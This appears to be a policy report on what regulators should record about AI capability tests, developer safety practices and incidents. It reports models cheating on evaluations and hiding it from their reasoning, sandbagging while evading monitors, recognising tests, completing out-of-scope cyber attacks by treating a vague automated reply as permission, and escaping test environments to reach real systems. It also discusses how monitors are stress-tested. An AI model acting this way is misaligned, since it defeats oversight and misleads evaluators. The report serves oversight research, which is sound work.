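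A reader who sees 29.2% without the words "classifiers off" might take it for the rate ordinary customers would encounter. As a trusted tester, AISI disables such filters to find out what the model itself can do, and it acknowledges that the public does not get models in this form.

The figure also mixes propensity with capability. AISI did not ask for these attacks, so an attempt reflects the model's propensity. But a run counts only if the attack succeeds, which also requires capability. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it never tried or because it tried and failed. Recording attempts and completed attacks separately would show which happened.

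The wording of instructions and replies also affects results. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still completed out-of-scope attacks, but only occasionally. Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Comparing its rate of out-of-scope attacks with another laboratory's would require both the instructions and the automated reply.

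### Runs, uncertainty and human baselines

In December 2026 AISI reported that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated, well-defended company network, in all 12 of its runs (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). Fewer runs leave a wider range of plausible rates. By the same standard, a model that failed all three of its runs could have a true success rate as high as 63%. A report that a model always or never solved a task therefore needs to include the number of runs.

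These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the model finds one weakness that works every time, testers learn a lot about that network from 12 runs on it, but much less about other networks.

Human baselines help make sense of a score, but they vary in who took part and what they had to do. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among the players who completed each level. Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, needed fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels. Because the median excludes people who gave up on a level, it sets a higher bar than the typical participant's performance. Participants also had no tools for running code, so ARC Prize warns against directly comparing their results with those from a third harness, in which Astra could write its own programs.

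Time horizons are measured in human completion time, so an error in the human baseline becomes an error in the result. AISI's figure of roughly 20 hours for an expert to complete its cyber simulation The Last Ones is an estimate rather than a recorded time. A record should state whether its baseline was estimated or measured. METR says human comparisons help predict performance on new tasks, but many of them stop being useful as models get very good.

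### Cheating

METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task rules out. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

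| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Since no task takes a person much longer than a day, 71 and 270 hours are both extrapolations.

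At 11.3 hours, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, but a score of 270 hours would have put it far ahead of everything else on the market. A developer that can choose the scoring rule after seeing the results could present its model either way.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found attempts to cheat by every model it checked. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 rate is based on 67 cases in 475 runs, so its margin of error is about 3 points either way. If the other models had similar numbers of runs, the differences between GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) could easily be due to chance.

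Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought, their written reasoning while working. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results. It used an automated monitor to count attempts, and treats the counts as minimums because the monitor can miss some. A record should therefore give the definition of cheating, the detection method, the number of cases and the score under each treatment of those cases. The number of cases also belongs with the propensity data, because it shows how the model behaves when a shortcut is available.

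### Signs that the model recognised the test

A model may act differently when it detects signs that its environment is artificial. AISI considers this the main limitation of its 29.2% figure. The bias could go in either direction, because some models may behave better when they appear to be observed, while others may attack more freely when the targets look fake.

The concern in capability tests is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being caught. A clean monitoring log would therefore be weak evidence that Astra did not sandbag, although this finding doesn't show that it sandbags in ordinary tests, where it has no such instructions.

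Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. The model may also have been aware in some of the other 58.9%, because such measures often depend on what the model writes down. OpenAI revised its system card to emphasise that one such measure covers only reasoning that appears in the chain of thought. The most useful entry would give the share of runs with visible signs of awareness, explain how the testers looked for them, and report the test results separately for runs with and without them.

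### Who ran the test, and when

OpenAI and AISI reached seemingly opposite conclusions about Astra. OpenAI says in its system card that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. But AISI found that Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

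Both results could be right. OpenAI's simulation used its own coding tasks, while AISI's cyber simulation drew on earlier incidents and ran without classifiers. But some of the fall in flags may reflect poorer detection, because OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. A regulator who had only the developer's result would have known about the improvement on coding tasks but not the deterioration elsewhere.

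Outside testers are not always more accurate, though. They have less experience getting a particular model to perform at its best, and they depend on the developer for access. When METR judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, it relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

They may not be fully independent, either. METR worked on Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An entry that read only "Independent evaluation by METR" would be misleading. The record should name the tester, describe its access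 and state who could stop publication.

A record needs both the day of the test and the day of publication, because a result can be badly out of date within months. In April 2026 AISI was testing Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, which simulates a small, weakly defended network. By December two models had solved the much harder Zero Energy, and AISI described the change since April as a rapid advance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

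### What the EU, California and STREAM ask for

Government testers have documented many of these details for some time. The US AI Safety Institute's joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model with its British counterpart (US AISI, 2024) has sections on agent design, the number and cost of attempts, uncertainty, sampling settings and transcript review. Developers' legal duties vary much more.

The Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice comes closest to a full record. In it, signatories describe which tasks they used in their evaluations, how they ran and scored them, and how they elicited the model's abilities. They compare the scores with human baselines where applicable, and with scores from other versions of the model and other test settings. They also attach available reports from independent evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

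The samples are a good idea because they let the AI Office look at behaviour directly, but five are too few to reliably catch cheating. If a model cheats in 12.6% of runs, as Sol did in AISI's tests, five random samples will contain no cheating about half the time (0.874^5 ≈ 0.51). The AI Office would need to ask for more samples whenever cheating could change the result.

California's SB 53 requires much less. Large developers need to provide only a summary, so a company could write that its tests found no catastrophic risk, name the outside firm that helped, and omit most of the twelve facts.

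The most detailed template is voluntary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, in six categories:

- the test's relevance to a real threat
- how the testers built and scored it
- how they elicited the model's abilities
- the model's performance, including uncertainty and the number of runs
- the baseline, human or otherwise
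- the interpretation of the results

For the categories on threat relevance and interpretation, the developer has to explain what a high score would show, because a model may answer hard questions about viruses without being able to help a novice grow one. STREAM also calls for developers to state what results would have overturned their conclusion. This is awkward to answer after the test, so it is good to settle it beforehand.

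McCaslin and colleagues intend STREAM both as a checklist for developers and as a tool for judging existing reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used it to judge three reports from the spring of 2025. STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological tests. A version for cyber tests would need extra fields, such as whether anyone was defending the network.

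### Measurements and verdicts

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety framework. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes this to internal test results and expert assessments. By the launch on 3 September, the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI describes the threshold as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and develop new ways of exploiting them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

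A "Critical" rating is a verdict, not a test score. To reach it, OpenAI had to write a threshold, choose the evidence and decide whether the evidence was enough. Another company with the same test results could reach a different verdict if its threshold were different, and OpenAI could change its own verdict by rewriting the threshold, without changing the model. Under the test for sorting the two kinds of record, the verdict therefore belongs with the company's safety practices, with a link to the measurements behind it.

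Evaluators can also reach a verdict when a measurement fails. METR had no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well have been right, but a database that stored only "below Critical" would hide how much it depended on judgement. An entry for a verdict should contain the text and version of the threshold, the evidence used, who decided and when, and whether they found that the model had crossed the threshold or only could not rule it out.

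### How much to publish

Detailed records also carry risks. Published test questions can end up in training data and spoil the test. Criminals can reuse prompts that get round a model's refusals, and they can follow the transcript of a successful attack on real software as a set of instructions.

But few of the twelve facts are dangerous in this way. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, shows how an evaluator can separate the dangerous facts from the rest. Irregular gave Astra tasks that targeted current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, so a success could expose a weakness in products people use. It published the success rates, which rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on the easy tasks, and withheld the technical details of live flaws.

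A reporting scheme could work the same way. The public would see the scores and the test conditions, including a plain description of the elicitation. Regulators and vetted evaluators would also get the transcripts, prompts and test questions, and the makers of any vulnerable software would get details of its flaws. Several developers already share such details privately with government institutes, but *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* argues that fuller public reports would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

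The drawback of tiered access is that the public has to trust whoever sees the unpublished records. If a developer says it has removed the cheating from a score, readers need someone with the transcripts to confirm it, and that person's terms of access should be public.

Some facts are still hard to classify as safe or unsafe to publish. For example, AISI reported that a successful run on Zero Energy cost a median of $168. Publishing that figure seems right even though it could interest attackers, because a hospital or bank needs it to decide how quickly to patch its systems, and it doesn't help anyone carry out an attack.

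### A filled record

The entries below record the Zero Energy test as an example, combining Mathur's account with Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). "To add" marks details that a formal filing would need to include but neither account gives.

The test also shows that a thirteenth field is needed, for known faults. A configuration error let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. AISI disclosed the error and plans to correct it. Without an entry for it, readers would think the models had broken in from outside.

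| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | GPT-6.2 Astra; checkpoint to add |
| Task set and version | Zero Energy, first version: take administrative control of the research section of a simulated company network with software patches from before September 2026 |
| Harness | Virtual machine with standard security-testing tools, no login details, internet off; agent software and version to add |
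| Elicitation and budget | Model received only the objective; median run of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168; token limit to add |
| Safeguards | Model's safeguards off; automated protection on the network, but no human or AI defenders |
| Runs | 12 completed, 12 successful |
| Uncertainty | Success rate of at least about 78% (one-sided 95% bound, if runs are independent) |
| Human baseline | To add |
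| Cheating | AISI's general practice is to review transcripts by hand; number of cases to add |
| Signs of test recognition | To add |
| Who ran it | AISI; the security company SpecterOps helped build the network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design; terms of access to add |
| Date | Published 1 December 2026; test dates to add |
| Known faults | Models started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended |
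| Comparisons | GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs, one more cut short by an infrastructure fault, median cost $429. GPT-5.6 Sol: no successes, number of runs to add |
| Limits on interpretation | Not proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or evade a capable security team |

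## What to record about what a developer does about risks

The Zero Energy record describes what an OpenAI model can do to a company network. To judge whether OpenAI takes enough care with such a model, a regulator also needs data on what OpenAI does about the risks. For example, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published in August, a month after the Hugging Face breach, states that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity.

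That target does not show how long alerts take in practice. A log of alert times would, but it still would not reveal how much dangerous activity the system never picks up. Data on safety practices therefore comes in three levels of evidence:

- commitment: what the company says it will do (alerts within 30 minutes)
- implementation: proof that it did so (a log of alert times)
- effectiveness: proof that the practice works (the share of staged break-ins that the system catches)

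The table gives an example field at each level for the main practices.

| Practice | Commitment | Implementation | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Tests the company will finish before release (list) | Share of those tests finished before release (%) | Serious faults that the tests missed and others found later (number per model) |
| Safeguards | Share of traffic that filters will cover (%) | Share of traffic that filters did cover (%) | Share of outside testers' attacks that the filters stopped (%) |
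| Monitoring of internal and external use | Longest time from alert to review (hours) | Share of agent activity monitored (%); actual time from alert to review (hours) | Share of staged incidents caught (%) |
| Security of model weights | Security standard and deadline (date) | Accounts with standing access to the weights (number) | Share of a hired attack team's attempts that the company detected (%) |
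| Incident response | Longest time to withdraw a faulty model (hours) | Emergency drills held (number per year) | Time to withdraw a model in an unannounced drill (hours) |
| Staff reporting channels | Deadline for answering a report (days) | Share of reports answered on time (%) | Share of staff who would use the channel, in an anonymous survey (%) |
| Decisions to delay or restrict | Findings that trigger a delay (list) | Length of each delay (days) | Share of known faults fixed by the end of the delay (%) |

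A company that reports a percentage should state what it is a percentage of. Suppose a company runs 95 agents for an hour each and five for 12 hours each, and monitors only the short runs. It has monitored 95% of its runs but only 61% of its agent-hours, and the long runs probably carry more of the risk. A company that reports the median time from alert to review should also report the time within which staff reviewed 95% of alerts, because the median could be 20 minutes even if one alert in twenty waited all weekend.

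A regulator also needs to multiply coverage by the catch rate. A monitor that covers 90% of activity and catches 80% of staged incidents would catch about 72% of real ones, provided that real incidents resemble the staged ones and are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity. The number of staged incidents also matters because, by the same arithmetic as for the 12 Zero Energy runs, a company needs about 59 catches without a miss before it can claim a catch rate of at least 95% with reasonable confidence (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05).

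OpenAI's August post makes unusually specific commitments on monitoring. OpenAI requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If OpenAI meets its targets, a model could continue for about an hour after the system first detects something. OpenAI also estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do. This figure doesn't measure how much activity is monitored or how well the monitoring works.

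The post does not include actual alert times or a catch rate. Outside testers later provided some evidence of effectiveness. In October, METR (2026) announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A public record of such a test should give the number and severity of the vulnerabilities and the date the company fixed each one. The test methods should go only to the company and the regulator.

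### What California and Europe require

The framework that SB 53 requires consists of commitments. A large developer must also describe in it how it reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company, how it responds to critical safety incidents, and how it manages the risk that a model will get around oversight during internal use. But the law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" these subjects. A developer that promised to monitor internal use "as appropriate" might comply without including any numbers in its framework.

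The transparency report partly covers implementation, because large developers must summarise the steps they took to follow the framework for the model in question. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, which gives the summaries some legal weight. However, it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a vague statement is hard to prove false.

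The confidential summaries on internal use have no required minimum content. At best, they show that the company assessed the risk and what it concluded. Cal OES would learn far more if companies also reported their monitoring coverage or the results of staged incidents.

SB 53 is more concrete about staff reporting. Large developers must give employees who work on critical-safety risks an anonymous channel for reporting dangers. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must also show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. These duties would produce good data on implementation, but the data stays in the company's files. From 2027, the state Attorney General will publish yearly aggregate figures covering only the employee reports that the office has reviewed. SB 53's whistleblower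 protections also leave out many people who might notice a problem, such as an engineer with no safety role, who would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The EU AI Office's Code of Practice goes further on implementation. Its signatories commit to documenting how they carry out its safety chapter, assigning responsibility for risks throughout the organisation, and giving the people responsible enough resources. They also commit to basing any decision to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model on whether its risks are acceptable.

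The code also covers effectiveness in principle, since it requires mitigations good enough to keep the risks acceptable. However, each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning, but it can't compare two companies' results unless they measured the same thing. The security commitment sensibly exempts models less capable than one that anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little from stealing them.

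*Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and others, describes SB 53 as an approach that trusts companies to design their own practices and relies on government to verify whether those practices work. Judging by the documents it requires, the law is better equipped for trusting companies than for verifying their practices. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen the organisations that can test and assess companies' claims.

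### Voluntary reports and indexes

Among voluntary schemes, the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, comes closest to a common form. The OECD launched the framework in February 2025. Organisations answer a seven-part questionnaire on subjects from risk assessment and security to content labelling, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round that April. The answers are mostly free text, and nobody grades them. They therefore contain commitments and descriptions of implementation, but little that helps a reader compare companies.

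The Foundation Model Transparency Index compares companies on how much they disclose. Academic researchers give each company a point for each of 100 specified pieces of information it reveals about its main model and how it built and released it. In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since the researchers revised the 100 items and added companies. A high score also doesn't show that a company's safety practices are strong, because a company that describes its poor monitoring can earn more points than one that monitors well but doesn't disclose it.

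The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index tries to judge the practices themselves. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collects evidence on each company from public documents and a survey, and a panel of independent experts uses it to grade the companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) got a D or lower.

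The institute's evidence on incident response shows that such grades rest on uneven material. For Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, its entry on a framework for reporting serious incidents is "No information found", which could mean that a company had no framework or that it had not published one. Z.ai told the institute that it could withdraw a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours, had tested this in the past year, and had held at least one live emergency drill. OpenAI cited a real case, in which it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. A good record would combine the two kinds of answer by stating how many hours a real withdrawal took.

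Survey answers are still self-reported, but outsiders can sometimes confirm them. In answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed METR and Apollo Research among the organisations that had tested early versions of its o3 model. Either could have confirmed the testing and said how long it lasted.

### Anthropic's disclosure of 31 August 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cyber tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), published a month later, describes the company's response. The post is long and often candid, so it is a fair test of how much information a voluntary disclosure can supply.

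| Practice | What Anthropic disclosed | Fields still empty |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | It paused external cyber evaluations, and internal ones briefly, then resumed both under stricter rules | Days paused; number of tests affected |
| Safeguards | A new classifier for test environments blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person | Share of attempts stopped; false alarms |
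| Monitoring | Offline monitoring now covers "most" other internal use of frontier agents | Share of activity monitored; hours from alert to review |
| Security of model weights | It cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default | Accounts before and after; results of attack tests |
| Incident response | It was analysing the incidents and planning an independent review with METR | Hours from first break-in to discovery |
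| Staff reporting channels | Nothing | Number of reports; days to answer |
| Decisions to delay or restrict | It paused higher-risk training environments for "several weeks", and had frozen changes to its production environments for about a month in April | Exact dates; number of environments still paused |

The training environments in the last row are simulated tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward. Some have faults that let the model get the reward by cheating. During the April freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems like these, and reinstated them only after fixing them. This is good implementation evidence because it shows that the company looked for problems and acted on what it found.

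The share of environments that a review flags does not show how many faulty ones it missed. If that share fell to 5% in the next review, the environments might have improved or the reviewers might have become less careful. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It would be useful to record the share of dismissed warnings that later proved correct and the share of deliberately planted faults that reviewers found.

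One experiment in the post bears on effectiveness. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that either let models cheat in an earlier training run or turned out to be open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while none of the public Claude models Anthropic tested misbehaved as badly. The experiment suggests that removing such environments is worth the effort, but it does not measure how well Anthropic's review finds them.

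Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The move was part of an effort that began in early April, long before the company disclosed the incidents, so it was not a response to them. Headcount also measures effort rather than results. According to the post, most teams had met their criteria for returning to other work by early summer, but a regulator can't tell what the engineers achieved without knowing those criteria.

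Later disclosures filled some of the gaps. In its alignment assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A record should therefore never say only that a model was "audited before release", but also how effective the audit was. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

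Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock-market listing that four models reached outside systems in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Sessions this long suggest that nobody stopped the runs quickly, although session length doesn't measure detection time. Safety regulators should get at least as much detail on this as investors do.

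The filing also described a delay of more than a month to the first stage of a new model's training. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. These may well be the same delay, which a database could count twice. Each entry for a delay should therefore give the model, the stage of training, the start and end dates, and the reason.

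Anthropic also told the public that it had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how severe the issues were and how many remain open, since it could come from a company with excellent security staff or one that had neglected its systems for years. Anthropic's new waiting period is easier to check. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. For this commitment, the implementation field is the number of days the company actually waited, and the effectiveness field is the number of serious problems that staff found in that time.

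Records of delays could also matter in court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, as alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". A dated list of each time safety staff asked for a delay, and what management decided, would do much more to prove or refute that allegation than a safety framework would.

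### Who checks

A company can fill in every field itself, including the ones on effectiveness, so the data needs outside checks. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual outside audits from 2028. An audit that compares a company's conduct with its own framework can show whether the company followed it, but a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Yearly audits are also infrequent for an industry where safety practices change within months. Anthropic rebuilt its review of training environments in about a month and changed its monitoring again in August, so an auditor who arrived at the end of the year would depend on dated records of what had been in force before.

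In the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, leading developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The government may want more than a pledge. In an interview that October, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action. According to MeriTalk, he said the government would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work. Reporting to boards would make it harder for directors to claim ignorance, but the public would not see the auditors' findings unless someone published them.

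#### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside researchers working inside the company with access like an employee's. Embedded evaluators are better suited than auditors to testing whether safety measures work, because they can follow up on something unexpected, while an auditor typically checks a list.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the more open of the two. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without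 revealing the redacted content. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the firm they evaluate, and that METR will publish its results.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the company's latest risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. That seems right, since an evaluator with a large contract at stake has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be.

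OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, and their tasks come close to a list of effectiveness questions:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
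- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview, and that Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

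The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes a six-person Apollo team that will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The weak point is that OpenAI chooses the interviewees, so Apollo may never hear some information that it would otherwise ask OpenAI to confirm.

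METR's earlier work shows the value of publication rights. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on the danger from models that automate AI research, and that section relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR also expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review. On a form with a box for "risk assessment completed", the original report would have counted as a success despite these weaknesses.

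Every outside check therefore needs its own entry. The entry should record the access and publication terms already discussed for capability tests, who paid for the check, what other business the company has with the reviewer, who chose the interviewees, how many requests for information the company refused, and how many redactions it required.

### Does such data reward paperwork?

Critics of detailed reporting can argue that it favours companies that are good at paperwork. A developer with a large compliance team could fill in all 21 fields in the table above while its engineers ignored the results. Z.ai gave some of the most complete answers on incident response that the Future of Life Institute received, but its overall grade was a D. Reporting also takes up time that staff could spend on safety.

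This objection is strong against commitments but weaker against evidence of effectiveness. A compliance team can write a monitoring policy on its own, but it can't make a monitor catch an incident that an outsider stages without warning. Regulators can therefore reward paperwork less by asking for short commitments and putting most of their effort into tests. Where possible, they should use data that developers already generate, such as alert logs and access lists, so that reporting takes little extra time.

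Companies can still game measurements of results. If a regulator judges monitoring by the time from alert to review, staff can close alerts after a glance. Recording related measurements together makes this harder. If a company reviews alerts faster but catches fewer staged incidents, its reviews have probably become less careful. Similarly, the number of security faults fixed is more informative alongside the number that an attack team can still exploit.

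The objection is partly right. Staged incidents resemble dangers that somebody has already imagined, and Anthropic's auditing failed on behaviour that its tests had not targeted. No set of fields can guarantee that a company is ready for something new. A regulator should treat a good record as useful evidence that a company can handle known problems, and keep asking embedded evaluators to look for others.

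### The cost for smaller firms

Some of these checks would be much harder for a small company to afford than a large one. Apollo's assessment alone will take 24 person-months of work. For a firm with 50 employees, or 600 person-months a year, an exercise on that scale would equal 4% of annual labour, even if outsiders did most of it. Monitoring costs rise and fall with use, but an audit or a staged attack costs much the same whether the company has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

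The existing laws require less of smaller firms. SB 53 requires frameworks, internal-use summaries and anonymous staff channels only from developers above its revenue threshold, and the EU code lets smaller signatories shorten their Model Reports. Few of the smaller firms still covered are small in the ordinary sense, because training a model above California's computing threshold probably costs tens of millions of dollars.

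Revenue is a poor guide to danger, though. A well-funded laboratory with no product could train a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and California would require neither a framework nor a summary of its internal use. The Legislature recognised part of this problem when it passed the law. It found that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation might then be needed.

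A fairer approach would tie the evidence a developer must provide to what its models can do. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would report a few implementation figures from its own systems, such as the share of agent activity it monitors and the number of accounts with access to its weights. Only developers whose models reached a set level of capability would have to pay for staged attacks and outside evaluators. These would still be expensive for a small firm that reached that level. A government that wanted to protect competition could help pay for them rather than exempt the firm, because an exemption would leave the public with less information about the same risk.

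## Which incidents to report, and what each report should contain

An incident report draws on both of the records described so far, because it has to identify the model involved and the safeguards that failed to stop it or stopped it just in time. The designers of a reporting scheme must first decide which events trigger a report. The trigger should be broad enough that the regulator hears about a new kind of failure before somebody is hurt, but narrow enough that staff can find the serious reports among the trivial ones.

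### Actual harm or increased risk

The OECD, whose definitions several other schemes borrow, uses "incident" narrowly, for events that have already led to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm may be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human, labour or intellectual-property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The definition sets no minimum severity. In *AI Incidents*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase count a fake image of an explosion at a US government building as an incident because it briefly moved the stock market. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm a "hazard".

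The EU AI Act is narrower. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists the outcomes that make an incident "serious": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The deadlines in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. A company has to report only outcomes that have already happened, but it must do so once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused them.

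California's SB 53 covers both harm and risk. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

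Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes a further condition, that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

The table applies these definitions and Representative Moran's proposed federal AI Incident Reporting Act to one real event and three hypothetical ones. The answers are interpretations of the wording, not official rulings.

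| Event | OECD | EU code | SB 53 | Moran bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model sends 20 visa applications to the real State Department, which processes none | Hazard | Probably not reportable | Not reportable, unless the model also deceived its developer | Unclear |
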